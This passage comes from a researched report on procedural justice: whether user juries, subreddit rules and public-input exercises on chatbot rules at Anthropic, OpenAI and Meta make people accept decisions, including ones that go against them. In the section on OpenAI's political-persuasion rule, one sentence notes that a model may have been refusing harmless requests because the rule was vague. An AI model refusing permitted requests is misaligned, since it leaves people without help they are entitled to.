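| Digital jury | −0.55 | 28% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 51% |

The expert panel scored reliably higher than both the jury and the algorithm, although the researchers had expected the jury to come first because it was independent and democratic. The other gaps could be due to chance, so the order of the bottom three is uncertain. The jury and the algorithm differed by only 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.62, yet Micek and Solovey cite this study as showing that users see juries as more legitimate than algorithms.

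Participants' comments suggest why the jury did poorly. Many liked group decisions, and 42% said groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, which helps juries and expert panels equally. But 36% named the jury as the least impartial process, compared with 8% for the experts. People may like group decisions but doubt that ordinary Facebook users can put their opinions aside.

Agreeing with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Each one-step increase in agreement added 1.87 points to the score, slightly more than the 1.81-point gap between the best and worst processes. If agreement had five levels, as in the study's preliminary survey, going from complete disagreement to complete agreement would add about 7.5 points, or four times that gap. The researchers set the outcomes at random, so this result can't simply reflect people with a high opinion of Facebook agreeing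 with more of its decisions.

Whether people agreed with a decision affected a jury's scores about as much as it affected those of the other processes. If juries made unwelcome decisions easier to accept, disagreement should have lowered their scores less, but Pan and colleagues found no sign of this. This counts against the claim that people accept bad outcomes from fair procedures. However, the study deliberately used nine highly contentious posts, for which outcomes matter more than they would for ordinary spam. It also described each process only briefly, and a jury that published its reasons might do better.

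The study appears to conflict with the Twitter survey, where people's judgments of the process correlated with overall fairness more closely than agreement did. The Twitter respondents described their own experience, and people who feel wronged may rate every part of the process harshly. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the process themselves, so their comparison is more reliable, though it applies to bystanders and not to people whose own posts are at stake. Participants also had no rule to follow, so the study measured their beliefs and not their compliance.

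Juries of users already operate on a large scale in China. *Digital jurors social media communal content moderation as civic participation* (2025) is an interview study of the jury systems on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Weibo, a microblogging site. Users vote on cases without seeing each other's votes. Researchers could use the companies' records to test whether people break fewer rules after serving as jurors, though simply comparing jurors with other users would be misleading because jurors choose to serve.

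### What thousands of subreddits can show

If user-made rules worked better, communities with different rules might differ in how their members feel about being governed. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind. They used archived web pages to reconstruct the rules of 5,225 subreddits between April 2018 and December 2023, and found 67,545 different rules. They sorted these by tone and subject with a language model. They used other software to find posts and comments in which members discussed how their community was run, and to classify whether they were positive.

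Members were more positive in communities that had rules about who could take part, how to format and label posts, and advertising. They were also more positive where rules emphasised what people should do ("be nice") instead of what they must not do ("don't be mean"). When a community added a rule, members' views improved immediately, but the improvement usually shrank after about six months.

Large subreddits have different rules from small ones, and support groups have different rules from joke forums, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of a rule with the effect of size or topic. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each community:

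weight of a community with the rule = 1 ÷ probability that a community like it has the rule

If one in five communities of a certain size and topic restricts who can take part, each one that does counts five times. Communities without the rule are weighted by the inverse of their probability of not having it. After weighting, the two groups are alike in size and topic.

Weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. A conscientious moderator may write clear rules, answer messages promptly and apologise for mistakes, and members may be happy because of the apologies. Copying that moderator's rules would then not make members of another community happier. Comparing members' mood before and after a rule change has a similar problem. Communities often change their rules in response to events, so mood may improve because the trouble that prompted the new rule has passed,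 though this wouldn't explain why it later worsens again.

The study also measures only what members say about their moderators, not how often they break rules, and a subreddit can get constant spam even if its regular members are content. It doesn't record whether moderators wrote a rule alone, asked for comments or held a vote. The same data might show this, because moderators who consult members often do so in public posts. Comparing rules that followed a consultation with similar rules that didn't would be informative but not conclusive, because moderators who consult are likely to differ in other ways.

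### The missing experiment

In its guide, SMGI advises platforms to announce proposed rules and invite comments, reasoning that people are more likely to see a policy as fair if they had a chance to shape it. None of the three platform studies described in the guide tested this. Researchers have run many large trials on moderation, but they usually vary how users encounter rules that someone else wrote. For example, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a trial, with 97,616 Reddit users, of a tool that automatically guides people as they write a post, based on the moderators' rules. In *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, Kim, McDonald and colleagues randomly varied whether people joining new Nextdoor groups saw an announcement of the community guidelines.

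A trial of participation could use similar methods. A subreddit planning a new rule could show the draft to all its active members, invite only a random half to comment on it, and later compare violations between the halves. Moderators would need to judge posts without knowing who was invited, because they might go easier on people who had helped.

That design would show only how participation affects the people invited. To find out whether a community's other members also comply more, researchers would have to randomise whole communities. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* shows that this is feasible. The researchers recruited people through advertisements and randomly assigned each person to one of six subreddits they had created for four weeks of discussion. In two of the subreddits, they set and emphasised civility norms. A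 future study could let members write the norms in some communities and impose the same norms on others.

Six communities would be too few, because members influence one another. One persistent troublemaker can ruin a whole forum, so 100 people in the same forum provide less information than 100 people in separate ones. A standard formula shows how much less:

effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

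Here m is the number of people in each community and r is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between communities. With 600 people in six communities of 100, even an r of only 0.05 reduces the effective sample to 600 ÷ 5.95, or about 101 people. Adding members to each community would help little, so researchers would need dozens of communities. Reddit has enough. Software such as PolicyKit, which Micek and Solovey mention, already lets online groups write and enforce their own rules.

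## What have public-input exercises on AI behaviour shown?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked about a thousand people or more how a chatbot should behave. These exercises come closer to shared rule-making than most online forums, because the answers can go into the document that a company trains its model on. Their organisers mainly wanted to learn what people want and whether a model can reflect it. The exercises provide much less evidence on whether people then accept the model's decisions more readily.

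### Writing a constitution from public statements

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project used the public's statements and votes to write a constitution for an AI model. They trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

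Researchers running one public-input exercise on AI behaviour recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

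Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers told them in the instructions that the result would be rules for training a chatbot. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and asked people to cast 30 votes before adding statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

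The researchers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil. One such request was for the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. The training method therefore limited what participants could ask for, however many might have agreed.

To choose among the 275, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

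group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48, far below the cut-off of 0.723. If group A is twice as large as group B, the statement fails even though 80% of all participants agree with it. A statement equally popular in both groups needs about 85% support in each to pass. This scoring rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also leaves out most of the issues that divide people, on which a company might most want guidance.

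The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable and the training would be likely to work. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model judges pairs of answers against these instructions.

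Participants had more influence here than in an ordinary consultation, because they supplied most of the ideas in the constitution. But the researchers chose the scoring method, the cut-off and the final wording.

### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

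The two models had the same training data, settings and random seeds, so any systematic difference between them should come from the constitutions. Huang and colleagues tested both on standard sets of questions. They also had paid raters chat with two models at once and pick the better answer at each turn. They collected 500 comparisons for each pair.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
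|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert wins into points. On the usual scale, the gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

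expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 2 points means winning 50.3% of the time, and a gap of 22 points means winning 53.2%. The harmlessness gap was only just statistically significant. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the results table, and the second label would reverse the ranking. Under either label, raters saw little difference between the models.

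The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information for a definite answer. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, which included age, religion and race. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, as one might expect from a constitution that stressed accessibility.

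Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The answers from the public's model were slightly less similar to every political group's than the other model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. Participants apparently wanted a chatbot that keeps out of politics, and following that preference may make a model's answers less like their own.

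All these results are about the models. Raters judged which answer was more helpful or less harmful. Their judgements don't show whether they would accept a refusal more readily if they knew the public had helped write the rules. Huang and colleagues call for more realistic tests of how people are affected by taking part or by using a model trained on public principles.

If raters who compare the two models' answers side by side hardly prefer one model to the other, users who never hear of the exercise and see only the chatbot's answers are unlikely to notice much difference. The exercise did have some influence on Anthropic's product. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this research.

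### Comparing people's preferences with OpenAI's rules

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. One team asked 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should draw on when people ask for advice on divisive matters such as abortion, and combined the answers into a map showing which values participants thought wiser than others. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, report that 89% of participants thought the map was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. This measures acceptance, including among people who did not get their way, but participants were judging the map and had not used a chatbot trained on it.

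OpenAI then started collecting views itself. By February 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes to its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller study that August of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, which most of the world's population cannot.

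OpenAI asked each participant to review between 5 and 20 made-up requests on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. They were not asked to read the Model Spec. Ranking answers is easier than commenting on a long rulebook and shows what people want in practice, but someone else has to work out which rules the rankings imply.

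OpenAI compared people's rankings with its own rules, the Model Spec, by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to those rules. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

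The 80% figure is less impressive than it may seem. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work does, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might often have agreed with people even without seeing the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the agreement comes from the rules.

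A high rate of agreement also measures outcome favourability, because it means that the rules, as the ranking model applies them, usually favour the answers people like. People might like those answers just as much if OpenAI had never asked for their views, so the figure can't show that being asked made the rules more acceptable.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the material and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher picked up things that the automated method missed, for instance that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read the explanations of millions of people, so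 a larger exercise would have to rely more on automation. (Some researchers would go further and have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.)

OpenAI did not go back to the participants in either case to check that the proposals matched what they meant. It lists this as a limitation and also worries that a highly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find it hard to follow. That worry is well founded under the relational model, in which people value a say because it shows respect, since it is difficult to feel heard by an organisation that never tells you how it interpreted your views.

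### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, the old text allowed general persuasive content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition and makes clear that content for "an unspecified or broad audience" is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party.

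OpenAI (2025) published the new wording in the October version of its Model Spec. The chatbot may now write a speech supporting a candidate, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The old text also allowed general persuasion and banned manipulation, so participants clarified the rule more than they changed it. This can still matter to users if the model had been refusing harmless requests because the rule was vague.

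OpenAI refused a larger change in the same area, which would have let the chatbot produce political content tailored to particular people. Many participants wanted this, but the company thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great. It deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this and OpenAI had already expressed interest, but the company wanted to do more work on safeguards first. The October version still barred the model from writing erotica except in contexts such as science, history or art.

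OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious. Participants considered each request in isolation and had no reason to consider what might happen if campaigns sent millions of personalised messages. They also judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent. Discussion and expert advice might have changed some of their minds.

Still, public input had the least effect where participants and the company disagreed most. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that have higher authority in the Model Spec, and the ban on targeted political manipulation is at the highest level. Participants therefore had voice but little outcome control. The study does not report how they felt about the decisions, so it can't show whether people who asked for tailored political content accepted the refusal.

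### Collecting the reasons behind preferences

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a later dataset from the same participants, released in January 2026. After ranking the answers to a request, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

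The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for a factual answer without moral commentary, while another called for a discussion of patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The full dataset keeps such disagreements. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

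To score an answer with the full dataset, they add up a contribution from every criterion that the answer meets, then divide by the highest total possible:

contribution of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

If 16 people give one of the supplied criteria an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that a participant wrote has only one rating, because nobody else saw it, so a 6 from its author contributes 6 × 1 = 6 points. Giving more weight to criteria that more people have rated is sensible, but here it also favours the organisers' ideas over the participants' own. Showing each participant's suggestions to the others, as Polis does, would largely solve the problem.

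To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, ordering about 75% of pairs the same way.

The two figures differ because averaging hides a lot of disagreement. Nearly 40% of individual judgments went against the participants' own collective criteria, so a company that followed those criteria faithfully would still give many people an answer they liked less. A test of acceptance would have to show whether those people would put up with that answer because the criteria came from people like them, which rankings of answers cannot show.

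### Discussion at Meta's forums

Meta, which owns Facebook, has run Community Forums using a method called deliberative polling. A sample of the public receives briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts. Participants answer the same survey before and after. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) mentions a pilot on climate misinformation and a forum of over 6,000 people from 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University held a forum on chatbots.

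Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend. They discussed proposals on matters such as how humanlike chatbots should be and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them. A control group of 1,108 people completed both surveys but did not attend. Participants in every country rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10 for value, and they also came away with a better opinion of AI:

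| Country | Thought AI had a positive impact, before and after | Had used a chatbot, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

Spending a weekend learning about chatbots could by itself have made participants more accepting of AI, whether or not they had a say. The increase in use is closer to a change in behaviour, but the number of people who have ever used a chatbot can only go up, and discussing chatbots for a weekend gives people a good reason to try one. Neither figure shows whether participants became more willing to accept a chatbot's refusals, or to trust Meta to write its rules.

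The control group provides better evidence on the proposals themselves. For each proposal, Chang and colleagues calculated

effect of the forum = change among participants − change in the control group

The forum's effect was statistically significant for seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. With about 36 proposals, chance alone would produce around two significant results in each country, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions. The largest effect in Brazil was on support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. It fell by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. Discussion can therefore make people more demanding about the rules, which might make it harder for a company to win their approval.

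Self-selection weakens even this comparison. The polling company interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them, and 39% attended. Among those invited, only attendees received the second survey, so the researchers couldn't compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group. In Germany, participants already differed from the control group on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. Most of these gaps were under one point, but there were far more than chance would produce.

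It is also hard to tell what the forum changed at Meta. The company described it as a complement to the advice of experts and academics, and told Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, that it was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for Meta's Llama models, so participants who had spent a weekend discussing whether chatbots should be humanlike could not easily check whether their input had changed the rules.

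Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says the forum covered AI agents, including how they should offer proactive and personalised help. Meta has also gathered preferences without discussion. Its *Community Alignment* dataset contains about 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by more than 3,000 people, who explained some of their choices in their own words. The dataset is useful for training models that suit different cultures, but people who compare answers may have little sense that they have shaped a rule.

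### Who writes the rules now

Companies still make the final decision about their AI systems' rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Public feedback prompts some revisions, as do problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says many changes since 2024 have come from the public, through feedback forms, published criticism and organised exercises.

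Anthropic has replaced the constitution that Huang and colleagues used for comparison. The new one, published in January 2026, explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in particular ways, rather than listing separate principles. Anthropic staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

These two companies at least publish detailed rules. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed six other developers with no detailed specification available, including Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without a public document, outsiders can't tell whether a developer intended its chatbot's behaviour, and a company that does consult the public can't easily prove that it listened.

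People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*, published in September 2026, describes six universities that let students help make rules about how to use AI. Such rules may be better for measuring compliance than a chatbot's constitution, because they apply to people rather than a model.

### An experiment on refusals

The exercises show that public input can change a model or its rules, but they don't show whether people then behave differently when the model refuses a request. A chatbot company could find out by counting how often people try to get round a refusal.

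The simplest version would give everyone the same model and the same refusals, and vary only what users are told about a rule's origin. The company would pick a rule that its staff had written and members of the public had independently proposed. The overlap between the two constitutions in Anthropic's exercise suggests that such rules are easy to find. When the chatbot refused a request under that rule, a random third of users would read that the public had backed it, another third that the company's staff had written it, and the rest nothing about its origin. Both statements would be true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

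The researchers would then count how many people reworded the request to get the forbidden answer, and ask a sample how much they trusted the company. Some people reword a request because the chatbot misunderstood a harmless question, so the researchers would need to separate these cases from evasion without knowing which message each person had seen. They should also track who stops using the chatbot, since people who switch to a competitor no longer need to get round the restriction.

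A common rule of thumb shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who try to get round a refusal and d is the difference to detect. If p is 30% and public backing lowers it by 3 percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03², or about 3,700 people. That is more than took part in any of the chatbot exercises described here, but very few for a company with millions of users.

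Testing the effect of taking part would be harder. Suppose the company invited a random group of users to help write a rule and 39% of them came, as at Meta's forum. A 3-point effect on those who took part would shrink to about 1.2 points in a comparison of everyone invited with everyone not invited. Detecting that would take nearly 25,000 people per group, and more than 9,000 of those invited would have to attend, compared with just over 6,000 at Meta's forum on virtual reality. A short vote inside the app would be cheaper and might attract more of the people invited. If 80% of them voted, about 5,800 people per group would be enough to detect the same 3-point effect on participants, though a two-minute vote may well have a smaller effect.

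## Does a say still help people who lose or whose input changes nothing?

Almost any rule for an AI system will disappoint somebody. OpenAI turned down the tailored political content that many of its participants wanted, and a delivery timer that suits couriers may annoy customers. A company most needs procedural justice to work on the people who lose, because those who get what they want need little persuading. Most of the evidence comes from political scientists, who have long studied losers' consent in elections, referendums and consultations.

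### Procedure against outcome

Political scientists in Sweden ran 28 experiments that varied how a group reached a decision and whether people got the result they wanted. In 18 of them, participants read about a dispute, such as whether local schools should ban religious symbols, and said which side they favoured. They then read who had decided the matter (citizens, elected politicians or expert officials, for instance) and what the decision was. In nine more, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 each on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Some classes voted on how to use it, while representatives or experts decided for others. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 1,001 Swedish adults about local bans on begging, a live controversy.

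Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to "accept and comply with the decision" from 1 to 7. The table gives average effects on this willingness, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Comparison | Experiments | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct vote instead of experts or representatives | 15 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
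| Changes within one procedure, such as a secret or an open vote | 12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| A referendum instead of the local council, on begging | 1 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Across the first 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by the equivalent of two points on the original seven-point scale, while the procedure raised it by about a quarter of a point. Based on a simple average of the researchers' published estimates, the outcome's effect was more than seven times as strong as the procedure's, although the researchers describe it as about twice as strong. The outcome had a statistically significant effect in all 27 experiments, and the procedure did in only seven.

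The begging experiment helps to explain why so much other research has found that procedures matter. The researchers split each effect into a part that works through perceived fairness and a part that does not:

total effect = effect on perceived fairness × link between fairness and acceptance + direct effect

referendum: 0.123 × 0.467 − 0.034 ≈ 0.02

preferred outcome: 0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.42

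People thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision, and those who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the result. But getting the outcome they wanted raised people's fairness ratings twice as much as the referendum did. Part of the link between fairness and acceptance therefore exists because people who got their preferred outcome were more positive about both the process and the result. A survey that measured only perceived fairness and acceptance would overstate how much changing the procedure would increase acceptance.

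Two of the classroom experiments tested the effect of voice itself. When experts made the decision, letting students discuss the options beforehand raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by less than 0.02. When the class voted, discussion made no clear difference to either.

Breaking the rules had a clearer effect. In some classes, the experimenters sided with the losing option and made everyone vote again. Acceptance in those classes was 0.14 lower than after a fair vote, or about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a company could lose more acceptance by overturning a vote than it gained by holding one.

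Other evidence suggests that procedures do little for losers. American Facebook users cared more about whether they agreed with a moderation decision than about who had made it, and students at Brown who voted against a fine were at first no more cooperative when their group had chosen it. But the Swedish results concern single decisions, and the researchers think that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, even if they do little to help people accept a particular loss.

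### Comparing losers with other losers

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that researchers should compare participation with the status quo, in which elected representatives decide. Participation works by this standard if losers who had a say think the process fairer than losers who did not. They argue that researchers often use the wrong standard, which expects citizens to judge the process without regard to the result. Participation seems to fail that standard because losers nearly always think a process less fair than winners do.

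*Process vs. Outcome?* used twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants. One, described in the appendix, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine a plan for a centre in their municipality that would house 150 Syrian refugees. In all twelve experiments, people rated the participatory process as fairer than the representative one, even when the outcome was unfavourable. If participation made no difference and each experiment were equally likely to come out either way, the chance of all twelve favouring it would be 1 in 4,096.

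These findings are compatible with the Swedish ones. In the begging experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by about 0.7 points out of seven, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 1.5. So losers could think a referendum fairer than a council vote and still rate it less fair than winners did. However, the referendum barely changed how willing people were to accept the decision. Werner and Marien's result concerns perceived fairness, so it does not show that participation would make losers more willing to accept a decision that went against them.

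Their point about the standard matters for AI companies because users do not elect the people who write a chatbot's rules. Company staff usually decide the rules, which may seem less fair than a decision by a local council. Giving users a say could therefore improve perceived fairness more for a chatbot than it did in these experiments, though neither set of experiments tested this.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

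Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested losers' consent with a process that used AI to collect and present people's views. The 181 participants were online workers in the United States, recruited to include liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half took part in a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI interviewer, which asked about their lives and their opinions on three workplace issues. About a week later, everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

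After each vote, some participants saw a display of people who had given interviews, arranged from opponents to supporters of the proposal. A language model had estimated from the interviews how strongly each person would support it. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, where they could hear the person describe relevant experiences. They listened to about six minutes of recordings on average. 42 participants were interviewed and saw the display, 48 were only interviewed, 44 only saw the display and 47 did neither.

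The software then showed each participant the result they had opposed, and it selected the people in the display to make that result believable. On the minimum wage, supporters saw a crowd whose average predicted support was 41%, and opponents saw one whose average was 63%.

The researchers estimated the effects of the interview and the display separately and together:

score = baseline + interview effect + display effect + interaction + adjustments for background and earlier opinions

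The interaction applies only to people who had both. It shows whether the combination did more or less than the two separate effects added together. For trust, the combined effect is

0.19 + 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.37

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had neither:

| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
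| Willingness to comply | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The interview clearly made people feel heard, raising the average answer to the most direct question, "I felt heard during this process", by two points on a seven-point scale. But its effects on trust (p = .30) and willingness to comply (p = .55) were not statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, but they do not support the idea that people who feel heard will accept a decision that goes against them.

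The display did more for trust than the interview did. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain (p = .06), and looks weaker still in the individual questions behind that average. Willingness to abide by the specific decisions rose by 0.88 points out of seven, but willingness to adhere to decisions "even if I disagreed", which is closer to losers' consent, rose by only 0.14. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

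The display probably worked largely through transparency. People who saw it could find out who disagreed with them and why, while the others saw only the result and a brief justification. In follow-up interviews, some participants who had not seen the display described the process as a "black box" or suspected someone had rigged it. One who had seen it said people usually learn only the outcome of a vote, and valued seeing how others had voted. A company might therefore gain more trust by showing users the range of opinion behind a rule than by interviewing more of them.

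The interview and the display also worked less well together than their separate effects would suggest. The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview, but by 0.18 among those who had. Among people who saw the display, those who had given an interview trusted the process about a third of a standard deviation less than those who had not. Fulay and colleagues tentatively suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse when they lost. This would fit the theory of psychological ownership, since people who have put something of themselves into a decision may resent losing it.

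There are other possible explanations. Some people who had given an interview doubted that anyone had looked at their own profile, and the display may have drawn their attention to this. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 18 outcomes, so they could expect about one interaction to have a p-value below .05 even if none were real. The interaction for trust had a p-value of .04.

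Self-selection may have affected the interview results too. For the vote, the researchers invited back people who had already been interviewed and recruited new participants for the other groups. People willing to talk to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes may differ from people who sign up only to vote, though the analysis adjusted for many background characteristics. The decisions were also imaginary, so nobody had to comply with them. Because nobody won, the experiment can't show whether the display helps losers more than it helps winners.

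### Voice that nobody heeds

Being heard and then ignored may be worse than never being asked. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues ran experiments in which one person divided a reward and gave another an unfairly small share. Some recipients could first say what they thought was fair. This could make them more satisfied with a poor result. But when recipients learned that someone else also thought the result was unfair, those who had spoken could end up less satisfied than those who had not. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

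This could easily happen on a delivery platform, where couriers can compare notes. A courier who attended a roundtable may give the company the benefit of the doubt until colleagues point out that nothing has changed.

Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that participation without influence can make a decision less legitimate than no participation. He thought this was a particular danger at work, where managers have a stake in the result. A judge usually gains nothing from ruling either way, but an employer who consults staff about pay and then keeps it low saves money. People could also suspect an AI company of self-interest if it asks the public about a profitable feature and then keeps it.

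Survey results fit this account. Stacy Ulbig (2008) found that people who felt they had a strong voice in politics but were ignored trusted the political system less than people who felt they had little voice but were listened to. In surveys from 2021 and 2022 in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, people who had taken part in public deliberation generally trusted institutions more, but participants who disliked both the process and its outcome trusted them less than people who had never taken part. Neither result proves that unheeded participation lowers trust, since disappointed people may have been distrustful to begin with.

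Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) studied pseudo-voice in the workplace, their term for managers inviting employees' opinions with no intention of considering them. Employees who suspected this were less inclined to speak up, and their teams had more conflict. If chatbot users reacted the same way, a company that kept ignoring their feedback would hear less and less from them, and might mistake the silence for satisfaction.

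These findings seem to conflict with the 1990 experiment in which students felt more fairly treated even when they spoke too late to change their work goal. But those students had no particular reason to think the experimenter was insincere, heard no complaints from others and went home after one session. A say that changes nothing may help for as long as people believe somebody listened.

Research on politicians supports this condition. In a survey experiment and a case study, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues compared several ways politicians can respond to the public. Listening to people and explaining the decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, provided people believed the politicians had paid attention, but losers found this hard to believe. A company that rejects a popular request should therefore probably explain why, as OpenAI did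 over tailored political content, but the explanation may work least well on the people who made the request.

### Constitutions that ignored the public

Governments writing a new national constitution now usually invite the public to comment on drafts, though the comments seldom change much. In 2021, researchers ran two experiments to test whether such participation raises support anyway. They asked people to imagine that their country was drafting a constitution, showed them some or all of the text, and later contacted them again with a revised version.

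In the first experiment, 1,150 people in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland completed both rounds. They read five articles on subjects such as the right to life and the approval of taxes. Some groups voted on how to change each article, for example to permit or prohibit abortion. In the second round, one of these groups received every change its members had wanted, another received the opposite of every choice, and a third received a random mixture. The researchers compared them with a control group that could comment but did not vote.

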